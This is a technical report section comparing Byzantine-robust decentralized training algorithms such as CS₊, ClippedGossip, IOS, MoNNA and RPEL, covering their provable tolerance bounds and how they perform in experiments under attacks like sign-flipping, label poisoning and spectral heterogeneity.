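Estimates that are too high make a peer lose information from honest neighbours. In MoNNA, raising f by one removes two models from the average, because the peer waits for one fewer and drops one more. The peer in the table is therefore left with only its own model at f = 3. In remove-then-clip, a higher δₘₐₓ removes more neighbours and tends to shrink the radius for the rest. For IOS, an estimate of three in this network puts Wᵢ at 3/7, above the one-third limit, so the theorem no longer applies.

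Such losses can prevent consensus even without attackers. In the two-castle network, if each peer assumes it has one Byzantine neighbour, one exchange reduces the gap between the groups from 10 to 5 under IOS and to 6 under remove-then-clip. If each peer assumes it has two, it discards both models from the other castle, and the groups never move.

IOS lets each peer choose its own estimate of how many neighbours are Byzantine, so a high estimate at one exposed peer need not affect the others. MoNNA uses one f for the whole network, and remove-then-clip uses one δₘₐₓ, so even peers with no Byzantine neighbours discard models in every round. In the dumbbell network with different digits in each group, a peer at the end of the connecting link would discard the other group's model first under either IOS or remove-then-clip. Allowing for just one Byzantine neighbour would therefore cut the groups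 off from each other.

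## How many Byzantine neighbours can these algorithms provably tolerate?

The proofs described so far limit Byzantine influence in terms that are hard to compare. BRIDGE relies on a graph property that no efficient test can check, ClippedGossip on the square of a spectral gap, and IOS on a threshold that shrinks as the network grows. Gaucher and colleagues analyse several of the methods with one argument, prove a limit on the Byzantine weight that any guarantee of this kind can allow, and propose a rule, CS₊, that comes within a factor of two of that limit.

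### Summing differences robustly

Gossip averaging moves each peer towards its neighbours by a multiple of the differences between their models. The robust gossip framework keeps this form but replaces the plain sum of differences with a robust one, F:

xᵢ (new) = xᵢ − η · F(the differences xᵢ − xⱼ, with weights wᵢⱼ)

If F is the ordinary weighted sum, this is plain gossip. The communication step size η may be at most 1/μₘₐₓ, where μₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue of the honest subgraph's Laplacian. A peer can choose a safe value without knowing the network, because η = ½ always works with Metropolis-Hastings weights.

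Suppose a peer has differences z₁, …, zₙ with weights ω₁, …, ωₙ. F is a (b, ρ)-robust summation if, for every set S of neighbours that leaves out a total weight of at most b,

‖F − Σ over S of ωⱼzⱼ‖² ≤ ρ · b · Σ over S of ωⱼ‖zⱼ‖²

Think of S as the honest neighbours. The condition covers every possible S because the peer does not know which one is right. The left side is the squared error compared with the honest sum, and the right side is zero when b is zero or when all honest neighbours agree with the peer. A smaller ρ means a better rule. (This ρ is not the contraction constant of Wu and colleagues.)

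Clipping with a fixed radius can never satisfy the definition, because attackers could still move a peer when all honest differences are zero.

### Less disagreement, more bias

Let V be the mean squared distance of the honest models from their average, and let μ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph. If 2ρb is at most μ, one exchange guarantees two things:

- the mean squared distance of the new models from the old average is at most (1 − η(μ − 2ρb)) · V
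- the squared shift of the average is at most 2ρbη · V

Attackers cannot bias a peer that ignores its neighbours, but that peer's model never moves closer to its neighbours' models. Communication reduces the variance among honest peers' models but also lets attackers shift the average of those models.

The proof treats an exchange as honest gossip plus an error. Let D be the weighted sum of squared differences across all honest links. Honest gossip would lower the total squared distance from the average by at least ηD. The definition of robust summation, applied at every peer, limits the total squared error to 2ρbD, which can undo at most a fraction 2ρb/μ of this progress. The remaining guaranteed progress is positive exactly when 2ρb < μ.

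The bias adds up over repeated exchanges. The table applies the bounds to a rule with ρ = 2 in a complete network of 100 honest peers, where each link has weight 1, μ is 100 and η is 1/100. The last column gives the theorem's upper bound on the total shift of the honest models' average, divided by their initial root-mean-square distance from that average.

| Byzantine peers | Squared distance from the old average left after one exchange | Total shift after many exchanges |
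|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.7 |
| 24 | 96% | 48 |

With 24 Byzantine peers, the theorem still guarantees that the honest peers agree, but it puts almost no constraint on the model parameters they agree on. The number of attackers an algorithm tolerates therefore doesn't by itself show that the honest peers learn a good model.

For training, Gaucher and colleagues reuse the convergence theorem for MoNNA, which needs only a bound on how far an exchange reduces the spread and a bound on how far it shifts the average. The result covers non-convex losses, random batches and heterogeneous data. Write θ for 2ρb/μ and γ for μ/μₘₐₓ. With one exchange per gradient on a sparse network, the average squared gradient approaches a level of order

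ζ² / (γ²(1 − θ)²)

This level stays above zero even without attackers, so with few attackers the bound is weaker than ClippedGossip's. If peers exchange models about 1/(γ(1 − θ)) times per gradient, up to logarithmic factors, the level falls to order θζ²/(γ(1 − θ)²), which is zero without attackers. For γ = 0.05 and θ = ½, this takes about 40 exchanges per gradient, before the logarithmic factor.

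### ClippedGossip, nearest-neighbour averaging and CS₊

Two of the earlier methods are special cases. ClippedGossip uses the sum of clipped differences as F, which is a robust summation with ρ = 4 when the clipping radius is the one from the method's proof. Computing that radius requires knowing which nodes are honest.

The averaging rule in MoNNA corresponds to the geometric trimmed sum (GTS). In GTS, a peer drops the longest differences, up to a total weight of b, and adds up the rest. If dropping the last difference in full would exceed b, the peer drops only part of its weight. On a complete network with equal weights and a suitable step size, GTS is nearest-neighbour averaging. GTS also has ρ = 4, and a peer can compute it on any network once it has a value for b.

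CS₊, short for practical clipped sum, clips every difference at the threshold

τ = the largest length such that differences at least that long have a total weight of 2b or more

When all links have weight 1, τ is the 2b-th largest length. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, a 2024 paper by the same researchers, had already derived computable clipping rules, but analysed them only for averaging, not for training.

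The peer from the previous section holds 10 in a complete network of seven. Its honest neighbours hold 9, 8, 4 and 3, and its Byzantine neighbours send 13 and 37. With b = 2, the threshold is the fourth-largest difference from 10, which is 3.

| Neighbour's model | Length of difference | Under GTS | Under CS₊ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (Byzantine) | 27 | dropped | 3 |
| 3 (honest) | 7 | dropped | 3 |
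| 4 (honest) | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 13 (Byzantine) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 (honest) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 (honest) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New model (η = 1/7) | | 9.14 | 9.57 |

The honest sum would have taken the peer to 7.71, so GTS does better here. But the attackers could do more damage to GTS by both sending a value just under 16. GTS would then drop the honest 3 and 4 and return almost 11.29, while CS₊ would still return 9.57. No pair of messages can push CS₊ above 9.71 or below 6.14.

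In this example, the squared error in the sum is at most 196 for CS₊ but can come arbitrarily close to 625 for GTS. The definition allows up to 360 here for ρ = 2 and 720 for ρ = 4, so GTS cannot satisfy it with ρ = 2.

The squared error of CS₊ is at most 2b times the sum in the definition. CS₊ clips differences with a total weight of about 2b, of which at most b is Byzantine, so the honest clipped weight is between b and 2b. The attackers add at most bτ to the error. Clipping shortens each clipped honest difference by its original length minus τ. Since these differences have a total weight of at least b, the −τ terms cancel the attackers' bτ, and the error is at most the weighted sum of the original lengths. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that sum is at most the honest clipped weight times the sum in the definition, which gives the bound.

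If a peer could clip exactly b of honest weight, ρ would be 1. An oracle that knows which neighbours are honest can do this, but Gaucher and colleagues left open whether any practical rule can.

CS₊ also tolerates an underestimate of b better than the removal rules do. A peer that sets b = 5 clips at the tenth-longest difference. If it actually has nine Byzantine neighbours, at least one of the ten longest differences is honest, and τ is no longer than that one. The theorem no longer applies, but the attackers' influence stays bounded, whereas ten attackers could make it arbitrarily large.

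Peers do not have to wait for every message. If a peer updates as soon as the missing messages have a total weight of at most b, its ρ rises to at most ρ + √ρ, which is about 3.41 for CS₊.

### The limit on any guarantee

The one-step theorem requires 2ρb < μ, so CS₊ needs

4b < μ

and a rule with ρ = 1 would need 2b < μ. Gaucher and colleagues prove that no algorithm of any kind can do better than 2b < μ if its guarantee depends only on b and μ.

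An algorithm only has to reduce the honest models' mean squared distance from their original average to at most r times its starting value, for some r < 1. Older work on approximate consensus set the stricter condition that peers agree on a point inside the convex hull of the honest starting models (the set of all their weighted averages). With f Byzantine peers and d coordinates, iterative methods need at least (d + 2)f + 1 peers to meet that condition, which is 100,003 peers for one attacker and a model of 100,000 parameters.

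The proof uses three groups of peers that look alike. In the smallest useful version, each group is a triangle, and each peer also has one link to each of the other two triangles. One triangle is entirely Byzantine, but the honest peers do not know which. Each honest peer has one Byzantine neighbour, so b = 1. The two honest triangles, joined by three links, have μ = 2, so 2b = μ.

Suppose the peers in triangle 1 hold 0, those in triangle 2 report 0 and those in triangle 3 report 10. If triangle 3 is Byzantine, the honest peers already agree on 0, and the algorithm must leave them there because any change would raise their error above zero. If triangle 2 is Byzantine instead, the peers in triangle 1 receive the same messages, so they must still stay at 0.

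Now suppose triangle 1 holds 0, triangle 2 holds 10, and triangle 3 is Byzantine. Triangle 3 reports 0 to triangle 1 and 10 to triangle 2. By the same reasoning, neither honest triangle can move from its starting value toward the true average of 5.

Larger groups do not help. Suppose each group has 1,000 peers, all linked to one another, and each peer has eight links to each of the other groups. Every honest peer then has 1,007 honest neighbours and eight Byzantine ones, so fewer than 1% of its neighbours are Byzantine. But μ is only 16, because it reflects the few links between the groups, so 2b = μ and the same argument applies.

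In a complete network with equal weights, μ is the number of honest peers and b the number of Byzantine ones, so 2b < μ means that fewer than a third of all peers are Byzantine. Yang and colleagues trace this limit to the original generals problem, in which no algorithm works unless more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. With a central server, rules such as the median can tolerate almost half of the peers being Byzantine. Without a server, Byzantine peers can send different messages to different honest peers, as triangle 3 does.

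### What the limit leaves open for a particular network

The theorem shows that for every pair of values with 2b ≥ μ there is some network on which an algorithm fails, but not that algorithms fail on every such network.

The earlier example with a single Byzantine peer Z shows the difference. Z is linked to all six peers of the two joined triangles, so b is again 1 and μ is again 2. Trimming and ClippedGossip both fail in this network. Classical agreement protocols work, however, if the peers know the network, know that at most one of them is Byzantine, and may relay one another's messages. They work because fewer than a third of the seven peers are Byzantine and the network stays connected if any two peers are removed. All six honest peers then obtain the same list of seven values, at least six of them correct. If they drop the highest and lowest values and average the other five, the squared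 error is at most V/5.

So b and μ leave out relevant information, since two networks with the same values of both can differ completely in Byzantine tolerance. The example relies on relaying everything, which takes a lot of communication, and none of the training methods in this report do it.

Other measures of connectivity might capture more of it. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) uses r-robustness, which Heath LeBlanc and colleagues introduced in 2013. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-empty, disjoint groups of peers, at least one group contains a peer with r or more neighbours outside its own group. An r-robust graph is still (r − k)-robust after every peer loses up to k incoming links, which makes the measure convenient for analysing rules that discard neighbours. The two joined triangles are 1-robust, and the two castles are 2-robust. Gaucher and colleagues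 suggest studying how this measure relates to algebraic connectivity.

Checking 4b < μ directly requires knowing where the Byzantine peers are, because μ is computed on the honest subgraph. A conservative test avoids this. When every link has weight 1, removing a peer lowers the algebraic connectivity by at most 1, so CS₊'s guarantee holds against any f Byzantine peers, wherever they are, if the whole network's algebraic connectivity is above 5f. A computer can check this quickly even for large networks, unlike BRIDGE's reduced-graph condition.

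CS₊ needs many honest neighbours. The algebraic connectivity μ cannot be much larger than any peer's number of links, so 4b < μ implies that every honest peer has at least 4b honest neighbours. On any ring of honest peers, the condition allows no Byzantine neighbours.

### One hundred honest peers

In a complete network, most of the conditions can be expressed as a number of Byzantine peers. The table assumes 100 honest peers and links of equal weight.

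| Guarantee | Condition in this network | Most Byzantine peers |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for any guarantee based on b and μ | 2b < 100 | 49 |
| BRIDGE-T (i.i.d. data only) | 2b < 100 | 49 |
| CS₊ | 4b < 100 | 24 |
| GTS, or ClippedGossip with its unknowable radius | 8b < 100 | 12 |
| MoNNA's own theorem, one exchange | 11b ≤ 100 + b | 10 |
| ClippedGossip's own theorem, one exchange | Byzantine weight below γ²/32 | 3 |
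| Consensus condition of Wu and colleagues | 8b√100 ≤ 100 | 1 |

The last row uses the IOS condition as Gaucher and colleagues restate it. With IOS's own constants, the condition allows no Byzantine peers at this size. With 10,000 honest peers, the restated condition allows 12 Byzantine peers, while CS₊ allows 2,499.

The new analysis raises the number of Byzantine neighbours that ClippedGossip provably tolerates from 3 to 12 without changing the algorithm. The theorem of He and colleagues was stricter than the method required, at least for a single exchange. MoNNA's own proof allows 24 if peers exchange models many times per gradient, twice what the framework gives for GTS. This higher number is possible because MoNNA uses signed broadcasts to stop Byzantine peers from sending different models to different peers, while the framework lets them do so.

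BRIDGE-T matches the upper limit. If each of 100 honest peers ignores b of its 99 honest neighbours, any group that receives nothing from outside must have at least 100 − b members. The network can therefore contain two separate groups of this kind only if b is at least 50. However, BRIDGE-T's guarantee of a good model holds only for i.i.d. data.

### Pulling models from random peers

All these conditions depend on a fixed graph, and an attacker who can choose which peers to corrupt will choose the most damaging places in it. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, remove the fixed graph. In their method, RPEL (robust pull-based epidemic learning), each honest peer does the following in every round:

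1. Update its momentum with a new gradient and take a local step.
2. Choose s other peers at random and request their models.
3. Combine these s models and its own with a robust rule from the server setting.

Because peers pull models instead of pushing them, Byzantine peers can send a model to an honest peer only when that peer happens to request one, though they can answer each request with a different model. If peers chose their own recipients, Byzantine peers could send to everyone in every round.

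The number of Byzantine peers in a sample varies by chance. Let b̂ be an upper bound on the largest number that any honest peer draws in any round. The aggregation rule must then tolerate a Byzantine fraction of b̂/(s + 1), which El Mrini and colleagues call the effective adversarial fraction. This can far exceed the Byzantine share of the network. With 100 peers, ten of them Byzantine, and s = 15, they set b̂ to 7 for 200 rounds of training, so the rule must tolerate 44% Byzantine models in the worst sample.

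The advantage appears in large networks because, for a fixed Byzantine share, the number of models each peer samples per round, s, only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of peers, n. The total number of messages per round is then of order n log n instead of n². In a simulation of 100,000 peers over 200 rounds, with 10% of the peers Byzantine, sampling 30 random models per round appeared to be enough to keep an honest majority in every sample. On a fixed graph, according to El Mrini and colleagues, each honest peer would need at least 20,001 neighbours to guarantee an honest majority.

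Sampling 30 peers leaves little margin. The chance of drawing 16 or more Byzantine peers in one sample is about 4 in a billion, but 90,000 honest peers draw 18 million samples in 200 rounds, so the chance that at least one sample has a Byzantine majority is about 6%. With s = 40, it falls to 0.04%. The paper's general formula is much more conservative and requires 683 models for 99% certainty.

An honest majority is also not enough for the convergence proof. Let κ be the rule's worst squared error divided by the variance of the honest models in the sample. The proof needs

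κ + 1/(s + 1 − b̂) < 1/6

No rule can have a κ below b̂/(s + 1 − 2b̂), because b̂ honest peers with unusual data cannot be distinguished from b̂ attackers. The effective adversarial fraction therefore has to be below 12.5%, and 44% is far above the range the theorem covers. If 10% of peers are Byzantine, keeping every sample below 12.5% requires several thousand models per round at this scale, rather than 30. The number of models still grows logarithmically, but with a large constant.

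When the conditions hold, the theorem covers non-convex losses and heterogeneous data, and the remaining error is of order (b̂ + 1)/(s + 1) · ζ². This matches the best possible order with a server, since b̂/(s + 1) is of the same order as the Byzantine share. RPEL also assumes that any peer can contact any other equally easily, so sensors that reach only their physical neighbours cannot use it.

### The guarantees side by side

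In the table, δ is the largest Byzantine weight around an honest peer, and γ is the spectral gap as each paper defines it. "Any" in the data column means the theorem allows heterogeneous data. The last column omits constant factors.

| Algorithm | What a peer must know | Condition on neighbours or network | Data | Loss | Do honest peers reach consensus? | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
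| ByRDiE | bound b on Byzantine peers in the network | every reduced graph has a source component of b + 1 peers | i.i.d. | convex, with strictly convex regulariser | yes | from limited data only |
| BRIDGE-T | same | same | i.i.d. | strongly convex, or locally so around stationary points | yes | from limited data only |
| UBAR | share of honest neighbours | connected honest subgraph | i.i.d. | no theorem in the final version | assumed in the first version | no bound in the final version |
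| BALANCE | nothing about Byzantine peers | no limit on Byzantine weight | i.i.d. | strongly convex or non-convex | not shown | batch noise, plus a term that grows as steps shrink |
| ClippedGossip | which neighbours are honest | δ at most a small constant times γ² | any | non-convex | yes | δζ²/γ² |
| GT-PD-L | bound on δ | limit on δ that tightens with the number of rounds | any | strongly convex average | up to the remaining error | (δτ)²/(η²c²), plus smaller terms |
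| IOS | number of Byzantine neighbours | contraction constant ρ below λ/(8√N) | any | non-convex | yes | ρ²N(σ² + ζ²ₘₐₓ) |
| MoNNA | bound f on Byzantine peers in the network | complete network, n ≥ 11f | any | non-convex | yes | (f/n)ζ² |
| Remove-then-clip | bound on δ | δ at most of order γ² | any | non-convex | disagreement bounded within the proof | δζ²/γ² |
| CS₊ | bound b on Byzantine weight | 4b < μ | any | non-convex | yes | θζ²/(γ(1 − θ)²) with several exchanges |
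| RPEL | Byzantine peers in the network and its size | every peer can reach every other; few attackers in each sample | any | non-convex | yes, with high probability | (b̂ + 1)/(s + 1) · ζ² |

The fourth column from the left can reasonably be read as a quality ranking, since a theorem for heterogeneous data covers more cases. The condition column can't be read as a scale from strict to lenient, because BRIDGE's condition depends on the number of Byzantine peers in the whole network and on which links could disappear, whereas CS₊'s depends on the sum of weights around each peer and on an eigenvalue.

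Which algorithm has a guarantee depends on the network. In the two-castle network, with each of the six honest peers linked to one Byzantine peer, BRIDGE's condition holds for b = 1. CS₊ has no guarantee there because it requires 4b < μ, and μ is 4. In another network, 50 honest peers are all linked to one another, and 30 Byzantine peers are spread out so that each honest peer has five of them as neighbours. CS₊ has a guarantee here because 4b = 20 is less than μ = 50. BRIDGE with b = 30 cannot run because it needs 61 neighbours at every peer, and each honest peer has only 54.

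The conditions for ClippedGossip, remove-then-clip and CS₊ are easier to compare because all three limit Byzantine weight in terms of a spectral property of the honest subgraph. CS₊ tolerates far more Byzantine weight on large sparse networks because its condition involves μ itself, while the other two involve the square of a spectral gap that is already small on such networks.

The remaining errors are also not directly comparable. ClippedGossip's bound is for the average of the honest models, which no peer holds, while the bounds for MoNNA, CS₊ and RPEL are for each peer's own model. IOS's bound uses the most unusual peer's gradient, while ClippedGossip's uses an average over peers. GT-PD-L bounds the distance from the best model rather than a gradient. BALANCE needs no limit on Byzantine weight only because its bound already assumes the worst case.

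None of the error bounds for heterogeneous data reaches zero while Byzantine peers have influence. Zhang and colleagues try to reach zero error by first identifying the Byzantine peers statistically and then training without them. Exact convergence then requires some assumption under which attackers can be distinguished from honest peers with unusual data.

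## Which algorithms hold up in experiments, and under which attacks?

Many experiments on these algorithms use more Byzantine peers than the theorems allow, so they are the main evidence on how the algorithms perform under attacks of realistic size. Their results conflict, with ClippedGossip and IOS each leading one comparison and failing in another. Most of the conflict comes from differences in the attack, data, network and clipping radius.

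The common attacks fall into a few types.

| Attack | What the Byzantine peers send | What the attack tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | random numbers, usually far from every honest model | whether a rule handles obvious outliers |
| Sign-flipping | models that point away from the honest average | whether a steady pull in a harmful direction adds up |
| Small coordinated shift (ALIE) | models inside the normal spread of honest ones, all off to the same side | whether harm can build up unnoticed |
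| Duplication | copies of one honest peer's model | whether a rule overrates models that agree |
| Isolation | models that cancel the pull of the honest neighbours | whether a peer still learns from others |
| Dissensus and spectral heterogeneity | different models for different peers | whether honest groups drift apart |
| Label poisoning | models trained by the normal procedure on wrong labels | whether a rule copes with bad data |

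Some of these attacks have several names. Wu and colleagues describe sign-flipping as a form of inner product manipulation (IPM), which Gaucher and colleagues call Fall of Empires.

The strength of an attack matters as much as its type. If the attackers' models are too extreme, a rule that removes outliers discards all of them and training continues as if nobody had attacked. Gaucher and colleagues warn that tests with such extreme attacks make removal rules look better than they are. In their own tests, they tuned the attack strength separately for each honest peer and each rule.

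### Ten honest peers and two Byzantine ones

Wu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, training their linear digit classifier on the larger two-castle network under five attacks. They first gave each peer i.i.d. data, then images of only one digit.

On i.i.d. data, a peer that trained alone reached 90.2% accuracy, and plain averaging without an attack reached 91.7%. Under noise, isolation, duplication and the small shift, the median, the geometric median, Krum, the trimmed mean, ClippedGossip and IOS all stayed between 90.2% and 91.7%. Only sign-flipping made any of these rules do worse than training alone. The median and the geometric median fell to 87%, the trimmed mean to 86% and ClippedGossip to 36%, while IOS kept 91.7% and Krum 91.1%.

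When each peer has data for only one digit, a peer that trains alone reaches 10% accuracy. The aggregation rules differ clearly in accuracy under almost every attack. The table gives the honest peers' average accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | No attack | Noise | Sign-flipping | Isolation | Duplication | Small shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 91.7 | 15.8 | 49.0 | 10.0 | 91.7 | 91.1 |
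| Median | 77.6 | 80.2 | 74.6 | 33.4 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| Geometric median | 89.3 | 89.7 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 89.9 | 88.6 |
| Krum | 17.5 | 19.7 | 10.1 | 19.7 | 29.2 | 82.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 91.7 | 90.1 | 72.0 | 58.5 | 87.2 | 77.9 |
| ClippedGossip, fixed radius | 91.7 | 91.6 | 49.0 | 86.1 | 91.7 | 91.1 |
| IOS | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 82.8 |

IOS stays within 0.1 points of its attack-free result under noise, sign-flipping and isolation attacks. The peers knew how many Byzantine neighbours they had, and the hostile models were probably far enough from the honest ones for IOS to remove exactly the hostile ones. Gaucher and colleagues warn about this situation, so the three results are weak evidence of how IOS would perform against attackers who adapt to it.

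The trimmed mean does badly under the isolation attack because each peer also drops at least two honest values in every coordinate, so the attack has fewer honest values to cancel.

Krum improves from 17.5% to 82.6% under the small shift, likely because it adopts a single model. Without an attack, that model comes from a peer that has seen only one digit. The attackers' models are close to the average of the honest ones, so they contain information about all the digits, and adopting one of them works better. The median also improves under this attack.

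Wu and colleagues also tested decentralized RSA, in which a peer moves each coordinate by a fixed amount towards each neighbour's value, however far away that value is. Like clipping, this limits how far a neighbour can move a peer's model but not in which direction. Under sign-flipping, its accuracy was 90.0% on i.i.d. data but 11.4% when each peer held images of only one digit.

The results can depend heavily on the network. In a random network of the same size, the geometric median reached 73% under isolation instead of 10%, but ClippedGossip reached 21% under sign-flipping instead of 49%.

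### When the defence does more harm than the attack

Under the small shift, ClippedGossip beats IOS by more than eight points, but so does plain averaging, which has no defence. The attack lowers plain averaging's score by only 0.6 points, so nearly all of IOS's loss comes from IOS itself. The hostile models sit near the middle, so IOS removes honest models at the edge. Each peer has data for only one digit, so removing an honest model removes the only source of its digit. Duplication has a similar but smaller effect.

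This loss also depends on the network. In the irregular octopus network, the small shift lowered IOS only from 90.2% to 89.5%.

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports the same pattern for a much larger model, the image classifier ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-100. The Byzantine peers trained on wrong labels. In one test, the honest peers formed a line, and Byzantine peers held up to a third of the weight around an honest peer. IOS-type rules did better than plain weighted averaging on i.i.d. data. The trimmed mean, FABA and IOS got worse as the data became more heterogeneous. In the most heterogeneous case, they lost a great deal of accuracy, and plain weighted averaging did best.

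That is an argument against removal rules only when bad data is the worst that can happen. A peer that can send any message can send noise, and two peers doing so reduced plain averaging to 15.8% in the table above.

### Why ClippedGossip wins one comparison and loses another

He et al. tested ClippedGossip on heterogeneous digit data in two networks about as large as the one above, each with two attackers. One was a small-world network (mostly local links plus some random ones) with ten honest peers, and the other was a torus with nine. ClippedGossip did best and the geometric median second under IPM, ALIE, label poisoning and an attack that corrupts message bits.

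In the tests by Wu and colleagues, sign-flipping left the geometric median at 8.4% and ClippedGossip at 48.99%. The clipping radius, which they fixed at 0.3 for the one-digit data, explains much of ClippedGossip's result. Plain averaging gave exactly the same result and the same disagreement between peers. The two methods also match exactly under sign-flipping in the random network, at 20.89%. So clipping almost certainly never took effect in ClippedGossip, and its figures describe decentralized SGD without a defence.

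A smaller radius would have made a difference. By the end of training, the honest models were about 0.0007 from their average after each exchange, and the radius of 0.3 was more than 400 times that distance. An adaptive radius would have shrunk as the models came together. Wu and colleagues reasonably argue that the need to tune the radius is a weakness, because the right value depends on the task. On i.i.d. data they used 0.1, and clipping had some effect but still failed.

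The radius does not explain the geometric median's result. Giving each peer a single digit is about the most extreme split possible, and the geometric median lost 2.4 points under that split even without an attack. The attacks also differed in strength and form, even when they had the same name. He and colleagues compared ClippedGossip only with the geometric median, the trimmed mean and MOZI, so their tests don't show how it compares with IOS.

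### Attacks on the weakest part of the network

Gaucher and colleagues ran the same tests on IOS, ClippedGossip, CS₊ and GTS (nearest-neighbour averaging for sparse networks). They used momentum with all four, although Wu and colleagues had run IOS without it.

They also introduced the spectral heterogeneity attack, which pushes apart two halves of a network that have few links between them. Differences between such halves last longest as peers keep exchanging models, while differences between well-connected peers soon disappear. Dissensus, the earlier attack by He and colleagues, instead does the most harm in the next exchange.

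In the main test, 26 honest peers formed two groups of 13. Everyone in a group had links to everyone else in it and to eight peers in the other group. The peers trained a small convolutional network on digits for 300 rounds, with between one and 11 Byzantine neighbours each. The honest subgraph has an algebraic connectivity of 16, so the theory from the previous section gives thresholds to compare with:

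- GTS has a guarantee with one Byzantine neighbour per peer.
- CS₊ has a guarantee with up to three.
- No guarantee based on these two quantities can cover eight or more.

The spectral attack did more damage to GTS, IOS and ClippedGossip than dissensus or ALIE did, but CS₊ was highly resilient. Gaucher and colleagues report that the methods broke down in the order their theory predicts, and that nearest-neighbour averaging failed well before the limit.

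The same researchers designed both the best-performing rule and the attack that separates it from the other rules, which calls for some caution, although they tuned the attack's strength against CS₊ as well. A bigger reservation is that they ran each training test with one random seed, on a network with just the kind of bottleneck the attack exploits. They also tested simple averaging without training, repeated with six seeds, and separately tested random networks of 20 honest peers with varying numbers of links.

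ClippedGossip had an adaptive radius in these tests, so a badly chosen fixed radius cannot explain its failure. However, the formula differs slightly from the practical one that He and colleagues proposed, because it divides by the Byzantine weight, as the radius in ClippedGossip's proof does. For a peer with 20 honest and four Byzantine neighbours and equal weights, the radius is 2.5 times as large as under the practical formula, and the attackers can move the peer's model 2.5 times as far. The published results for ClippedGossip therefore cover several rules with different radii, and a ranking that includes it holds only for the radius used in that test.

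### What an accuracy figure can hide

Studies measure accuracy in different ways. Guo and colleagues (UBAR) and Fang and colleagues (BALANCE) report the accuracy or error of the worst honest peer. Wu and colleagues average over the honest peers. In most of their tests, He and colleagues average the honest models and then measure the accuracy of the resulting model.

These choices matter when an attack harms only some of the peers, because average accuracy alone doesn't show how the harm is distributed. If nine peers reach 91.7% and one is stuck at 10%, the average is 83.5%. IOS had a similar accuracy of 82.8% under the small shift, but the mean squared disagreement was only 6 × 10⁻⁷, so all ten peers held nearly the same model and were harmed about equally.

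Low disagreement among peers does not show that a defense worked. Under sign-flipping, the geometric median brought the peers to within a mean squared distance of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but their shared model was 8.4% accurate.

A successful attack can also leave accuracy high. On i.i.d. data, plain averaging reached 90.3% under isolation, but only because each peer had enough data of its own; training alone reached 90.2%. Disagreement between the peers was above 0.1, about as large as without any communication, so the attack had succeeded completely.

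Every comparison should include the result of training alone, but many papers leave it out. In tests by Wu and colleagues on i.i.d. data, cooperation improved on training alone by 1.5 points. Such a test can show that a defence causes harm, but it can hardly show that one is useful. When each peer holds only one digit, training alone does so badly that even a poor rule looks much better. Splits between these extremes are more realistic. For example, Gaucher and colleagues drew each peer's mix of classes at random, with one parameter controlling how uneven the mixes were.

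Averaging over the whole network can also hide or exaggerate a split between groups. When He and colleagues ran ClippedGossip on a dumbbell network under the dissensus attack, accuracy fell as they raised the Byzantine weight. At high weights, the average of all the models did worse than the average within each group. The groups had in effect split, as they did under the geometric median and the trimmed mean even without an attack. In CIFAR-10 tests by Gaucher and colleagues, attacks that pushed groups apart changed the training loss without always changing the test accuracy.

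Some attacks, such as backdoors, are designed to leave ordinary accuracy unchanged. A backdoored model behaves normally except on inputs that contain a particular trigger. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) includes a backdoor attack in its tests, but the comparisons above do not.

### How small the tests are

Wu and colleagues tested a linear classifier with fewer than 8,000 parameters. Gaucher and colleagues used a digit classifier with one convolutional layer and one linear layer, and their CIFAR-10 test had 16 honest peers.

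Recent work has used larger models, but mostly in networks that are just as small. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* tests models up to the size of ResNet-50 (about 26 million parameters) in networks of four to 13 peers. Some of these tests ran on Raspberry Pi computers. The existing method used for comparison was BALANCE.

*Screen Before You Fetch*, the revised SketchGuard paper (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025), tests 50 peers training image classifiers of about a million parameters and ten peers fine-tuning a small language model with 11.2 million parameters. These tests help separate the effect of the network from that of the data. With 20% of peers Byzantine and trying to reverse the direction of training, BALANCE's error fell only from 30% to 28% when the share of possible links rose from 15% to 100%. The error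 rose from 26% to 49% when the data went from nearly i.i.d. to highly uneven.

The trained models were still weak. On CIFAR-10, BALANCE had a 48% error rate even when it rejected the attackers' models, which is unsurprising with 500 training images per peer and 35 rounds of training. It's hard to tell from this how an attack would affect a model accurate enough to be useful.

El Mrini and colleagues tested RPEL, in which peers request models from randomly chosen others, with 100 peers on digits and 20 on CIFAR-10. With 20 peers, requesting six models per round gave accuracy as good as requesting all 19, and with 100 peers, 15 models were enough. They also ran fixed-network methods on random graphs with the same number of links. RPEL was much more robust than these methods, especially when each peer received few models, but it cannot run where peers can reach only their physical neighbours.

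Decentralized training without attackers has been run at a far larger scale. *Scaling Up Data Parallelism in Decentralized Deep Learning* (2025) reports training an image classifier on 1,008 GPUs. Accuracy reached 35% on a ring network and 56% on a torus, against an acceptable level of about 75%. A method that adapts the network during training reached about 73%. At this scale, sparse networks lose more accuracy without any attacker than ten peers lose under many of the attacks above. Experiments with ten to 50 peers cannot show how much a defence would add to that loss.

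### Do the models still work on new data?

Most theorems in earlier sections bound the error on the training objective. Ye and Ling were the first to analyze generalization error for decentralized SGD under Byzantine attack. Generalization error is the difference between a model's expected loss on new data and its loss on the training data.

Their method is to change one training example and bound how much the final average model's loss can change. If no single example matters much, the model cannot have fitted the training set too closely. For strongly convex losses, after many rounds, the bound on the generalization error is

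(M²/c) · [ 2/(sN) + 4Cρ N + 2Cχ√N ]

Here N is the number of honest peers, s is the number of examples each has, M bounds the length of the gradients, c is the least curvature of the loss, and C is a constant. The contraction constant ρ and the measure of unequal influence χ are those of Wu and colleagues, and the theorem needs the same strict limit on ρ.

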